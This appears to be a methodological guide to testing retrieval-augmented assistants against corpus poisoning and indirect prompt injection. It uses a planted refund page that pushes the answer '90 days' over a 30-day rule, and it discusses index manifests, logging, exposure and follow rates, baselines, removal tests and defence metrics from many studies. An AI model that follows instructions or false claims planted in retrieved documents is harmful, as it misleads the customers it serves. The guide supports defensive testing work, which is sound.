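| Version and settings of the chunking program | A new boundary can split the 30-day rule |
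| Embedding model and number format | The planted page may get a different rank |
| Index type, parameters and build identifier | Two builds can return different pages |
| Search filters and the account's permissions | An administrator may retrieve pages that customers cannot |
| Number of passages kept at each step, and the reranker | The fifth-ranked page may no longer reach the generator |
| Prompt template | A new instruction can change how the model handles conflicting pages |
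| Generator, temperature and other decoding settings | The chance of "90 days" changes |
| State of each cache | An old answer can replace a new one |
| Start and end times | A provider may have updated a model in between |

Which embedding model is used matters far more than the number format. Wang, Tallent and colleagues searched the same 5,000 documents with three models, using exact search. The top-50 lists from any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their documents on average. Their framework also logs driver and library versions, which belong in the snapshot too.

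A model's name may not be enough to identify it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules. Besides the usual vectors, the system (LightRAG) uses a language model to build a graph of the things the documents mention, with a description of each. The index was built on 5–7 September 2026 with a hosted model called `deepseek-v4-flash`. On 10 September, the provider began serving a newer model under the same name, and all the test runs came after that, so one model built the index and another wrote the answers. The tester should record the name requested, the name the service returns and the date, which can later be compared with the provider's announcements.

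### Documents, derived data and index

"Version" can refer to the source documents $D$, the chunks and vectors $X$ made from them, or the index $I$ that the retriever searches. They are related as follows:

$$X = f(D, c, m), \qquad I = g(X, \theta, o, r)$$

Here $c$ is the chunking program and its settings, $m$ the embedding model, $\theta$ the index parameters, $o$ the order in which the vectors arrive, and $r$ the random choices and thread timing during the build. Restoring the documents guarantees the same index only if the other five inputs are also the same. Testers can save the random seed, but they rarely record the order in which threads finish.

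A document version number is enough for some purposes. *DRAGOn* (2025), a RAG benchmark with a regularly updated corpus, ties each result to a dataset revision so that readers can compare systems tested on the same data. But the revision does not identify the index each system built from that data.

Index builds vary enough that researchers have to allow for it. When Martinico and colleagues compared their HNSW program with hnswlib, they judged the differences against the variation across three independent hnswlib builds. *Building Navigable Graphs Without Search in Three Composable Stages* (2026) reports two builds from 100 million vectors that had the same search quality but differed in 528 of 4.1 billion links, for an unknown reason. These two indexes would have different hashes, as would two unrelated indexes. A hash therefore identifies a build but doesn't show whether a difference matters.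 To find out, the tester has to send the same saved query vectors to both indexes and compare the results.

To reproduce a particular run, the tester should save the index instead of rebuilding it. This matters most when the planted page ranked close to the cutoff, and it is also necessary when a hosted model helped build the index. If He reran the same indexing program on the same documents, the newer model would build the graph, so He saved a copy of the index with every attack run. For a small corpus this takes little space, since the graph file for 850 chunks was 21.5 MB. Rebuilding is right when the tester wants to know whether the attack survives the shop's nightly rebuild.

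### A clean and a planted manifest

Suppose the tester builds the two versions of the refund assistant on different days. This is a shortened manifest for each, with invented hashes:

| Field | Clean | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 212 | 213 |
| `refund-policy.html` | 91d3… | 91d3… |
| `refund-update.html` (the planted page) | – | 5fa8… |
| Other 211 documents, combined | e20b… | e20b… |
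| Chunk settings | 200 tokens, no overlap | 200 tokens, no overlap |
| Chunks of `refund-policy.html` | 7c44… | d19e… |
| Chunks of the other 211 documents | 08fb… | 08fb… |
| Embedding model | embed-2, FP32 | embed-2, FP32 |
| Index | HNSW, build 31 | HNSW, build 32 |
| Passages in the context | 5 | 5 |
| Generator and temperature | model-a, 1.0 | model-a, 1.0 |

The two corpus versions have the same document hashes except for the planted page, as intended, and their settings match. Their build numbers have to differ because each corpus needs its own index. But the genuine refund page is split into different chunks in the two versions, even though its document hash is the same.

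The cause is an update to the chunking library between the two builds. The new release splits lists differently, which affects only the refund page because no other page has a list. The manifest records the chunk settings but not the library's version, so only the chunk hashes reveal the problem. In the planted version, "customers can claim a refund" is now in one chunk and "within 30 days" in the next. The assistant may say "90 days" more often partly because no single chunk states the correct rule. Without the hashes, the tester would attribute the whole increase to the planted page.

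A script can compare the manifests before each test and stop if it finds a difference that is not on a short list of expected ones. He used such scripts to check that the test questions and other frozen files had not changed and that no attack had written to a clean index.

The tester could also have avoided the problem by copying the finished clean index and adding the planted page to the copy. The genuine pages would then have kept their chunks and vectors.

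### Snapshots and table versions

Databases offer different ways to make such a copy. Qdrant's *Snapshots* describes a collection snapshot as an archive file with the data and configuration of one collection on one node (a machine in the cluster). A collection spread over three nodes therefore needs three snapshots. Qdrant's *Migration and Recovery Options* explains that a snapshot transfers the existing index, whereas Qdrant's migration tool inserts the vectors one by one and builds a new HNSW index.

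Two details of a Qdrant restore can invalidate a test. By default, Qdrant gives existing data priority over the snapshot's data, so restoring into a new collection leaves it empty unless the tester sets the priority to `snapshot`. Every attack then fails because the search returns nothing. Collection snapshots also leave out aliases, which are alternative names for a collection. If the assistant searches through an alias, it may still be using the old collection after the restore. The tester should also record the database version, because a snapshot works only on clusters with the same minor version.

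LanceDB creates a new numbered version of a table with every change, and a program can "check out" an old version to read it. LanceDB's *Versioning and Reproducibility* notes that index updates and compaction (merging files to save space) also raise the version number. Restoring an old version raises it too, so a new number does not always mean that the documents have changed. By default, LanceDB's `optimize()` command can delete versions older than seven days, but it keeps those with a tag, a readable label such as "baseline". A user can later move a tag to another version, so the manifest needs both the tag and the version number.

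LanceDB also supports branches, separate lines of a table's history that a user can change without affecting the main one. A tester could keep the clean corpus on one branch and the planted corpus on another. Each branch has its own version numbers, so "version 8" alone could refer to either corpus. Lance, LanceDB's storage format, recommends identifying a version by both branch and number.

OpenSearch Serverless, a hosted search service from AWS, takes hourly snapshots. A snapshot leaves out documents that arrive while it is in progress, so a page planted at that moment could be missing. AWS can restore a snapshot only to the original collection, so the tester cannot use one to set up a clean copy beside the collection that contains the planted page. Restored indexes also get new identifiers, and a manifest comparison would therefore show a change even if the contents were identical.

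Old versions of the corpus may expire before anyone needs them. Databricks, a data platform, keeps a table's history for 30 days by default but sets a separate limit for reading old versions, so a version could still appear in the history after its data is gone. If a shop might take three months to repair a fault, the tester should export the corpus and the index.

### What to log for each run

The manifest describes the system as a whole. Each run also needs its own log entry:

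| Field | Question that it answers later |
|---|---|
| Time, run number and hash of the manifest | Which system produced this answer, and did the results change on a certain date? |
| Customer's question and each search query as sent | Did a rewriting step change the search? |
| Identifier and text hash of every candidate passage | Did the search find the planted page, and in which wording? |
| Scores and order, before and after reranking | Which step dropped the page, and by how much did it miss? |
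| Exact prompt | What did the generator receive, and did the software cut anything off? |
| Requested and returned model name, settings and seed | Could the provider have changed the model? |
| Complete answer | Would another scoring rule count it as a success? |
| Cache hits, with the matched entries | Did the search and the model run at all? |

IBM's *Result Evaluation* notes that some common measures of retrieval quality require a unique identifier for every chunk. The log also needs a hash of each chunk's text, because an edited passage may keep its identifier. If the tester tries three wordings of the planted page under the same identifier, the hash shows which wording each run retrieved.

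Testers can correct scoring errors later if they save each answer in full. In one of He's experiments, an automatic scorer counted 15 and 13 correct answers out of 20 for two versions of the system. A review of the saved answers, with the versions hidden, raised the counts to 17 and 16.

The same experiment shows why the log needs the exact prompt. The system filtered out passages from documents not on an approved list. He added a genuine amendment to the building rules and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The two versions differed only in whether the amendment was on the list. Leaving it off should have hidden the amendment and lowered the score, but that version got the higher score, 17.

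The captured prompts showed why. He could trace the amendment's wording for 16 of the questions, and for 14 of them it had reached the generator through the graph's descriptions, which the filter did not check. None of it came through the passages. For two questions from an attack, the planted claim was in the descriptions in all six captured prompts and never in the passages. A log of passage identifiers alone would have shown no exposure in those runs.

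Complete logs can contain private text, such as a customer's name or order history. Testing with invented customer accounts avoids most of this problem. If the tester must use real conversations, the shop should restrict access to the logs and set a date for deleting them. Storing only a hash of each prompt lets the tester check whether two prompts were identical, but not rerun them. Hashing may not protect short texts either, because anyone who has the hashes can hash likely questions and look for a match. The logs also contain the planted page, so they should stay out of any folder that the assistant indexes.

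### When part of the system cannot be frozen

Testers cannot save a copy of a hosted model. They can save the pages a live web search returns and replay them to the generator, but the search engine may rank different pages first the next day. Since testers cannot keep the model or the search engine from changing, they can arrange the runs so that changes in either affect both conditions equally.

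Suppose the chance of "90 days" rises by 0.5 percentage points with every run, whether or not the planted page is there. The error in the page's measured effect then depends on the order of the 40 runs:

| Order | Error in the measured effect |
|---|---|
| 20 clean runs, then 20 planted | 10 points |
| Clean and planted in turn | 0.5 points |
| Clean, planted, planted, clean, repeated ten times | 0 |

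In the first order, the planted runs come 20 places later on average, which gives $20 \times 0.5 = 10$. In the last order, both conditions have the same average place. This order also limits the error from a sudden change, such as a model update, to a twentieth of the change, because the numbers of clean and planted runs after the change differ by at most one. With all the clean runs first, the error could equal the whole change.

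Mixing runs with and without the planted page requires both corpora to be ready at once, because planting and removing the page between runs would mean waiting for the index every time. Mixing does not help if an updated model reacts differently to the planted page, because the result is then an average of two effects. The tester can use the logged times to separate the runs before and after a known update.

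Even a server restart can make older runs unsuitable for comparison. In one set of tests, results for 8 of 72 questions could change between batches when the server restarted, while the planned statistical test could detect an effect on as few as five questions. The control and attack conditions therefore ran in the same batch wherever a restart could have affected the comparison.

Throughout the test, the tester can also repeat a control query that the planted page should not affect, such as whether the shop delivers to Ireland. A change in the retrieved passages suggests that the search or the index changed, while a lasting shift in the answers alone suggests that the generator did. Stable results are weaker evidence that nothing changed, because an update could alter how the model weighs two conflicting refund pages without affecting its answer about delivery to Ireland.

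## Following the planted document through each stage

With the candidate passages, the exact prompt and the answer in the log, the tester can see how far the planted refund page got in every trial. Three yes-or-no indicators are enough:

- $R$: the retriever returned the page among its candidates.
- $E$: the page survived reranking and reached the context, so the run has exposure.
- $Y$: the reply gave the target answer, "90 days".

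A page cannot reach the context unless the retriever has found it, so the rate of success through exposure is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(E \cap Y) = P(R)\; P(E \mid R)\; P(Y \mid E)$$

The vertical bar means "given". The last factor, the follow rate, is the share of exposed runs that give the target answer. The attack success rate can be higher than this product because some replies may contain "90 days" without exposure. Measuring how often that happens requires a clean baseline.

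Suppose two shops each run 100 trials, and every "90 days" reply comes from an exposed run:

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Page among the candidates | 100 | 40 |
| Page in the context | 90 | 20 |
| Reply says "90 days" | 18 | 18 |
| Follow rate | 20% | 90% |

Both shops have an attack success rate of 18%. If each limits its search to approved pages and this reduces exposure to 20%, A's rate falls to 4%, while B's stays at 18% because its exposure was already 20%. Switching both to a new generator with a follow rate of 20% would instead reduce B's rate to 4% and leave A's at 18%.

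Ranking the planted page higher could raise the attack's success rate to as much as 90% at shop B, but would add at most two percentage points at shop A. To do much better at A, an attacker would need more persuasive text.

### Fifteen runs with a marker

Eric (2026), in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* ("The full attack surface of RAG architecture"), traced a planted instruction through a small system that answers a refund question. The genuine policy gave 30 days. The planted document contained an instruction for the model and a marker, a distinctive string that a program can search for at each stage. The retriever ranked passages by the number of words they shared with the question and always put the genuine policy first, so it included the planted document only when it returned two passages instead of one.

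| Condition | Marker in corpus | Marker among retrieved passages | Marker in the model's input | Model obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus, one passage | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Planted document, one passage | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Planted document, two passages | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last two conditions look the same to someone who reads only the replies, but only the third tests the model. The third is weak evidence of resistance, because an attack that works in a quarter of exposed runs would still fail five times in a row 24% of the time. The five runs also used one planted text and one model. By contrast, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that with other attacks, a single planted text, once retrieved, could consistently take over the system's behaviour. A follow rate therefore applies only to the text and model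 tested.

Eric also read all fifteen replies, because a search for the marker misses replies that obey the planted instruction without using the marker, and wrongly flags replies that quote the marker while refusing.

Searching the prompt for the planted text is more reliable than checking document names. If the indexing program splits the planted page into two chunks and only the introduction reaches the context, a log of document names will show exposure even though the generator never received "90 days". Searching the prompt also finds text that arrived by another route, such as the graph descriptions in He's system.

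### Rates with the same name

Published studies use the same names for different parts of the chain. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) studies assistants that retrieve code examples and write new code from them. Its target answer is code with a particular security weakness. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) studies agents that save instructions from untrusted text and may act on them in a later session.

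| Measure | In the study of code | In the study of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success rate | Share of all queries with the planted example in the final context | Share of successful writes that later influence the agent |
| Attack success rate | Share of all queries with both exposure and the target weakness | Share of all cases in which the agent saves the planted instruction |

Suppose each study reported a retrieval success rate of 80% and an attack success rate of 50%. In the study of code, the whole attack would work for 50% of queries, and the follow rate would be 50/80, or 62.5%. In the study of memory, the two rates describe successive steps, so the whole attack would work in 40% of cases.

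Gadey and colleagues define a third measure, the target weakness rate, which is how often the weakness appears, whether or not the planted example reached the context. It corresponds to $P(Y)$, so it isn't enough on its own to show that the attack caused the weakness.

Tests with many planted documents need to record which one the search returned. The retrieval figure from Lu and colleagues leaves this out. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each of 323 queries in NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 documents. With one of their retrievers, 96.6% of queries returned at least one planted document in the top ten, but only 80.5% returned one written for that query. Using the larger figure would overstate exposure to the intended attack by about 16 percentage points.

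The third indicator depends on how the tester scores replies. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, saved the contexts for 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with one planted passage per question in the corpus, and generated answers with and without a defence called TrustRAG. The attacker's answer appeared as a string in 60 replies in both conditions, so the defence seemed to have no effect. A language-model judge, which counted only replies that endorsed the attacker's answer, found 35 without the defence and 11 with it. It marked another 9 replies without the defence and 10 with it as uncertain. Because both conditions used the same saved contexts, differences in retrieval cannot explain the result.

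### What frozen and end-to-end tests measure

If a tester freezes a context that contains the planted page, every call includes the page, so the test measures how often the generator follows the page in that context. If retrieval adds the page to the context in only 2% of runs, a tester needs about 1,000 end-to-end runs to get 20 replies generated with the page in context, but only 20 calls with a frozen context.

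Freezing also makes it easier to compare attacks. Lee and Kim (2026) call their version "Forced Exposure" in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. Under it, two forms of the same attack succeeded in 4.0% and 22.8% of cases, and the gap cannot come from one form ranking higher in the search.

An outsider cannot force a page into the model's context, so testers need end-to-end runs to find out what an outsider could achieve. *Rag 'n Roll* (2024) observed that researchers had mainly studied indirect prompt injection in isolation, and introduced a framework for testing complete RAG applications.

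A test labelled "end-to-end" may not include a search. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) uses the label for a test that put two planted documents directly into the context with five harmless ones. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4. Part of the gap may be due to temperature, which was 1.0 for GPT-5.3 and 0.3 for Llama 4.

In a separate test of 50 attacks, Thornton checked whether the search returned both documents. Vector search returned both for 19 attacks, while a combination of vector and word-matching search returned both for none. An attack that needs both documents would therefore have failed in the combined system, even if the generator would have followed them. This protection weakened when Thornton designed attacks against both kinds of search. The combined system then returned both documents in 20% to 44% of trials, depending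 on the configuration.

### Seven attacks on product search

Yin and colleagues ran the same attacks both with the candidate list frozen and end to end. They chose 200 queries for each of two retrievers, BM25, which matches words, and a vector (dense) retriever. For each query, they attacked the product that ranked sixth after reranking and, in a separate run, the one that ranked tenth. That gave 800 targets for each of seven attacks.

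The reranker received ten candidates and passed five to the generator, which recommended three. The generator could therefore recommend a product ranked sixth or tenth only if the attack first moved it into the top five.

In the frozen runs, Yin and colleagues replaced the product's listing with the altered version and kept the other nine candidates. In the end-to-end runs, they re-indexed the altered listing and searched again. The reranker ran in both cases, so their "frozen context" fixes the candidate list rather than the final context, and the frozen runs' success rate combines $P(E \mid R)$ with $P(Y \mid E)$.

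These are the results for products that had ranked tenth. Each success column gives the frozen rate first and the end-to-end rate second.

| Attack | Survived retrieval, BM25 | Success, BM25 | Survived retrieval, dense | Success, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOA | 50.5% | 41.0% → 12.0% | 68.0% | 46.0% → 17.5% |
| CORE-Review | 89.5% | 51.5% → 46.5% | 95.0% | 58.5% → 47.0% |
| CORE-Reason | 91.0% | 44.5% → 48.0% | 98.5% | 54.5% → 59.0% |
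| TAP | 89.5% | 57.0% → 39.5% | 87.0% | 56.5% → 41.0% |
| SRP | 74.0% | 2.0% → 1.0% | 79.5% | 2.5% → 1.0% |
| RAF | 78.0% | 1.5% → 2.5% | 75.5% | 2.0% → 1.5% |
| STS | 66.5% | 2.0% → 0.5% | 76.0% | 0.5% → 1.0% |
| Mean | 77.0% | 28.5% → 21.4% | 82.8% | 31.5% → 24.0% |

On average, 79.9% of the altered listings survived retrieval. The three attacks at the bottom of the table hardly worked even with the candidates frozen, which lowers the means. Without them, mean success with BM25 fell from 48.5% to 36.5%. CORE-Reason was the only one of the four stronger attacks to do better end to end. The small rises for RAF and STS amount to two listings and one listing, respectively.

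Converting the BM25 percentages into counts out of 200 shows where three of the attacks gained or lost ground:

| Attack and test | Among the candidates | In the context | Recommended | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOA, frozen | 200 | 130 | 82 | 63% |
| IOA, end to end | 101 | 31 | 24 | 77% |
| TAP, frozen | 200 | 119 | 114 | 96% |
| TAP, end to end | 179 | 81 | 79 | 98% |
| CORE-Reason, frozen | 200 | 120 | 89 | 74% |
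| CORE-Reason, end to end | 182 | 125 | 96 | 77% |

The search and the reranker, not the generator, caused IOA's fall from 41% to 12%. The search removed half of the listings, and the reranker kept most of the others out of the context. The follow rate rose because the 31 listings that got through were a selected group, not because the generator became easier to fool. TAP lost only 21 listings at the search, but 98 of the remaining 179 never reached the top five.

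The results come from product search and a single model, Qwen3-8B. Attacks that needed access to a model's weights also used Qwen3-8B, which favoured the attacker. The listings contained titles and short descriptions but no ratings or sales figures, which would be harder for an attacker to fake. Yin and colleagues balanced the sample between relevant and irrelevant products, so the averages do not describe an ordinary catalogue. The reranker and generator ran at temperature zero, so the percentages measure the share of queries an attack worked on, not how often it would work if a customer repeated the same query.

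### Errors in both directions

A frozen test can overstate an attack if the edit that carries the attack makes the page match the question less closely, as IOA's edit did. If the shop's tester rewrites the planted page and puts the new wording in fifth place in a saved context, the result shows how the generator handles that wording in fifth place, even though a fresh search might rank the page ninth.

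The edit can also make the document match the query better. CORE-Reason produced text closer to the query, and the retriever ranked it higher. For products that had ranked sixth, the attack's success rate with dense retrieval rose from 55.0% in the frozen test to 75.5% end to end. The mean success rate across the seven attacks also rose with dense retrieval, from 31.4% to 34.1%, but fell with BM25, from 34.3% to 32.0%.

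Testing without the reranker can hide how it moves the planted document up the ranking. In another frozen test, Yin and colleagues first sent all ten candidates straight to the generator and then added the reranker. Reordering the ten raised mean success by 16.5 points, and then keeping only the top five lowered it by 4.6 points.

Where the tester inserts the altered page also matters. IOA listings from the group that had ranked tenth reached the reranker's top three 66% of the time when they were tenth in its input, but only 31% of the time when they were sixth. The frozen runs kept these listings tenth, which may have made IOA look stronger than it would be after a fresh search.

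### Combining the two tests

Multiplying end-to-end exposure by the follow rate measured with frozen candidates can overestimate an attack's success rate. In Yin and colleagues' figures for CORE-Review with dense retrieval, exposure was 61.5% and the frozen follow rate was 86%, which predicts 52.9% success, but the measured rate was 47.0%. This was the largest error across the four stronger attacks and both retrievers for products that had ranked tenth.

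The estimate fails when the contexts in the frozen test differ from those a fresh search produces. *LeakDojo*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, studied the related problem of attacks that extract private data from a RAG system, and found that the attacker's queries and instructions contributed independently to the leak. A planted page's effects on retrieval and generation are less likely to be independent, because the same text affects both its rank and the generator's response.

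Exposed contexts also differ in their other documents. Sung and colleagues planted five documents for one query at a time in SciFact, a collection of 5,183 documents, and searched it with a combination of two retrievers. Every query returned a planted document in the top ten, and 54.7% also returned a relevant genuine one. Suppose the shop's 30-day page accompanies the planted page in 60% of exposed runs. If the follow rate is 10% in those runs and 80% in the rest, the overall rate is $0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 80\% = 38\%$. A tester who freezes a single context would measure 10% or 80%.

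A better method takes the frozen contexts from the end-to-end runs. If 20 of 100 runs have exposure, the tester saves all 20 contexts and sends each to the generator five times. This gives 100 replies without another search, and each kind of context appears about as often as it does for customers. The tester can then multiply the follow rate in these replies by the 20% exposure to get a second estimate of success through exposure, and compare it with the success rate in the original 100 runs.

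## Clean baselines and removal tests

Suppose the planted refund page is in the context in 80 of 100 runs, and 48 of those 80 replies give the answer "90 days". The stage indicators give a follow rate of 60%, but this does not show that the page caused those answers. The generator might have produced "90 days" anyway, or the planted page may have displaced the page with the 30-day rule, in which case any other page in its place would have had some of the same effect. To find out what the planted text itself contributes, the tester has to ask the same question under several controlled conditions.

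### Five versions of one context

Suppose the context holds five passages. On the clean corpus, the search returns four pages on related topics, A to D, and then the rule page, which gives the 30-day limit. When the planted page is added, it ranks third and pushes the rule page to sixth place, out of the context. The rates below are invented.

| Condition | Context | Replies that say "90 days" |
|---|---|---|
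| Planted page | A, B, planted page, C, D | 60% |
| Harmless twin | A, B, twin, C, D | 25% |
| Planted page removed, not replaced | A, B, C, D | 20% |
| Clean corpus | A, B, C, D, rule page | 5% |
| Planted page alone | Planted page | 85% |

The harmless twin is a page with the same topic and rank as the planted page but without its payload, the false claim or instruction. Adding the planted page raised the rate from 5% to 60%, and the conditions in between split this increase into three parts:

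$$60 - 5 = (60 - 25) + (25 - 20) + (20 - 5) = 35 + 5 + 15$$

The payload accounts for 35 points. Another 5 come from adding a page about refunds to the context, regardless of the claims in it, and 15 come from losing the rule page.

The split matters when the shop chooses a repair. If a filter deleted the planted page after the search had filled the context, and didn't fetch a replacement, the rate would stay at 20%. Removing the page from the corpus would let the search retrieve the rule page again and lower the rate to 5%.

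The 35 points measure the payload's effect when the rule page is missing. If both pages were in the context, the generator's answer could follow either one, so the effect could be quite different. The tester can check this by adding the rule page to the planted context as a sixth passage.

### What the model answers with nothing planted

The clean baseline can be well above zero. Dahal and Xiong ran the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions each from the HotpotQA and Natural Questions datasets, mainly with Llama-3-8B as the generator. Before they planted anything, 17 of the HotpotQA responses and 2 of the Natural Questions responses already contained the attacker's answer. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the HotpotQA figure was 8. The baseline therefore needs to be measured separately for each generator.

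With one passage planted per question, 60 of Llama-3-8B's HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's answer. Subtracting the 17 that contained it before the planting leaves 43, but a question-by-question comparison found 46 that contained it only after the planting. The numbers differ because three other answers contained it only before the planting, and subtracting the totals cancels these against three of the 46.

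An unusual target answer such as "97 days" would lower the baseline, but the generator may also be less likely to accept it than "90 days", so the test could understate the effect of a more plausible false answer.

The clean runs need their own caches and also control questions, like the one about delivery to Ireland. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) describes asking 100 unrelated control questions before and after planting 100 documents. The set of five retrieved passages changed for only one question, and no planted document appeared in any context.

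### A harmless twin

The twin of the refund page should have the same title, length and style but give no deadline, not even the correct one of 30 days. Stating the correct deadline would lower the rate of "90 days" answers in the twin's condition and make the payload look more effective than it is.

Sung and colleagues investigated why planted documents disrupt a search by comparing documents that contained only the words of the question with twins that added an attack payload. With a pretrained vector retriever on SciFact, five question-only documents per question lowered nDCG@10, a measure of search quality, from 0.713 to 0.269. With the payload added, it fell to 0.271. On NFCorpus, the question-only documents lowered the score more than those with the payload, from 0.345 to 0.137 compared with 0.205. Most of the harm to the ranking came from the match with the question, so a drop in search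 quality is not evidence that the payload had any effect. The study did not include a generator.

Planted documents sometimes push all the genuine evidence out of the retrieved results. With two retrievers combined, the top ten results included a relevant genuine document for 66.3% of SciFact questions on the clean corpus, 64.7% with one planted document per question, and 54.7% with five. A single planted document therefore seldom displaces all the evidence from a list of ten. The risk is greater in a context of five documents, where the only one with the rule may rank last.

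Changing a page's text can also change its rank. When Sung and colleagues replaced the payload with neutral corpus text of the same length, one retriever returned the planted documents 13.3 percentage points less often on NFCorpus. A clean twin of the planted page might therefore not reach the context in a fresh search, and the tester would then be comparing two levels of exposure. Putting the twin in a saved context, in the planted page's exact position, is safer. A separate fresh search with each page shows whether the payload affects retrieval.

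One twin may not be enough. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested whether defences that filter out planted passages were detecting them by their unusual length. They lengthened planted medical passages with either genuine prose or shuffled words. Two of the filters missed most of the passages lengthened with genuine prose but none of those lengthened with shuffled words, so the content of the added prose had made the difference. A third filter, one stage of the defence TrustRAG, missed none of the original planted passages but 83% of those lengthened with shuffled words. Someone who had tried only the genuine prose would have concluded that all three filters relied on length.

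For the refund page, the tester could write one twin about how to pack a return and another about who pays the postage. If the rate of "90 days" is 25% with the first and 10% with the second, the extra topic affects the rate, and the payload's effect is between 35 and 50 points.

### Removing the planted passage

In a removal test, the tester takes a saved context that led to the target answer, deletes the planted passage, keeps the other passages in order and runs the generator again. Dahal and Xiong call an answer injection-dependent if it was absent from the clean run, appeared after the passage was planted and disappeared after it was removed.

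| Answers out of 100 | HotpotQA, one planted passage | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the target after planting | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Contain it only after planting | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Also lose it after removal | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |

Nearly all the new target answers depended on the planted passages. The second column shows five exceptions. With five planted passages per question, every HotpotQA context consisted entirely of planted text, so removing it left the generator with no passages. For those five questions, the model gave the attacker's answer with an empty context but not with the clean one. The genuine passages seem to have prevented a mistake the model would otherwise make, and the attack seems to have worked partly by displacing them. Chance could also explain a few such cases.

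The contexts with one planted passage show the same pattern. The target answer came from 10 of the 21 HotpotQA contexts that still had all the supporting evidence, 31 of the 57 that had some, and 19 of the 22 that had none. But the three groups contain different questions, and those with no evidence in the context may be harder. Restoring the missing passage to the 22 contexts would help show whether the missing evidence or the difficulty of the questions explains the difference.

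Removing one passage can miss a model's reliance on retrieved text when the same claim appears elsewhere. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long reports, in which a figure from a chart often appears again in the text or the summary. They hid the passage that the benchmark listed as the source, then also hid every copy they had found. GPT-6.1 Sol initially answered 32 questions with copies correctly. It still answered 30 of them correctly when only the listed source was hidden, but only 17 when the copies were hidden too. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the initially correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the copies were hidden. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model.

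Yuan and colleagues distinguish between hiding one passage, which tests whether that passage is necessary, and hiding every copy, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. The 17 answers that persisted through both tests may have come from the model's training, inference or copies nobody had found.

In the shop, a saved summary of an earlier conversation could be such a copy, so the tester should search the prompt for every mention of 90 days before a removal test. If there are several planted pages, the tester should first remove them all together and then one at a time.

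*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) found a related effect with questions that need two pieces of evidence. Removing both reduced accuracy far more than removing either one, so the effects of single removals do not add up to the effect of removing both. The study also replaced passages with others on a related topic that did not support the answer. Replacement keeps the number of passages the same, which matters for generators sensitive to that number. Another control gave the model no passages. In the refund case, that run would show what the generator assumes about shops in general.

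### The planted passage alone

If the planted page alone produces the target answer, it is sufficient, at least when nothing contradicts it. Dahal and Xiong found that when they planted one passage per question, that passage alone reproduced the target answer in 57 of 60 cases on HotpotQA and 60 of 64 on Natural Questions. When they planted five, at least one was enough by itself in 96 of 96 and 91 of 92 cases, respectively. A combination of passages was therefore rarely necessary, and planting five probably helped mainly by leaving less room for genuine evidence.

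A page that succeeds alone can still fail in a real context, where the rule page competes with it. A planted page can also need a genuine page to succeed. For example, if the planted page states that refunds follow the warranty period and a genuine page gives the warranty as 90 days, neither page would produce the false answer alone, so removing either would remove it.

Dahal and Xiong looked for such combinations using 311 HotpotQA questions and planted passages designed to work only alongside a genuine one. Llama-3-8B gave the target answer for 27 questions. The planted passage was enough by itself for 17 of these, and only 7 required both passages. The 70-billion-parameter model gave 18 target answers, none of which required both. Combinations seem to be rare, but a tester who ran only the planted passage would miss them.

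### Defences that introduce failures

Testing a defence doubles the number of conditions, because the tester needs clean and planted runs with the defence off and on. Let $r_{c0}$ and $r_{c1}$ be the shares of clean runs that give the target answer without and with the defence, and $r_{p0}$ and $r_{p1}$ the same shares after planting. Dahal and Xiong define the net target reduction as

$$N = \text{prevented} - \text{introduced} = r_{p0} - r_{p1}$$

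A prevented answer gives the target only without the defence, and an introduced answer gives it only with the defence. The change on clean contexts is

$$H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}$$

where a positive $H$ means that the defence itself causes target answers. The sum of the two is a contrast:

$$N + H = (r_{p0} - r_{c0}) - (r_{p1} - r_{c1})$$

It measures how much the defence shrinks the gap between planted and clean runs.

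They tested three defences on the same saved contexts. KeywordAgg, adapted from a system called RobustRAG, answers from the passages separately and combines the results. TrustRAG filters suspicious passages and has the model resolve the remaining conflicts. The third is a line in the prompt that warns the model about unreliable evidence. The first two are adaptations, so the results do not grade the original products. These are the counts per 100 questions with one planted passage, where an answer counts if it contains the target as a string:

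| Dataset and defence | Clean, off → on | Planted, off → on | N | H | N + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| HotpotQA, warning | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | −12 | −13 | −25 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 2 → 3 | 64 → 42 | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Natural Questions, warning | 2 → 1 | 64 → 70 | −6 | −1 | −7 |
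| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 2 → 11 | 64 → 46 | 18 | 9 | 27 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Its contrast is still positive because the gap between planted and clean runs shrank from 43 to 31, but that happened only because the clean runs got worse. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG has a higher contrast than KeywordAgg even though it left more target answers after planting. The contrast is therefore misleading unless $N$, $H$ and the remaining rate are reported with it.

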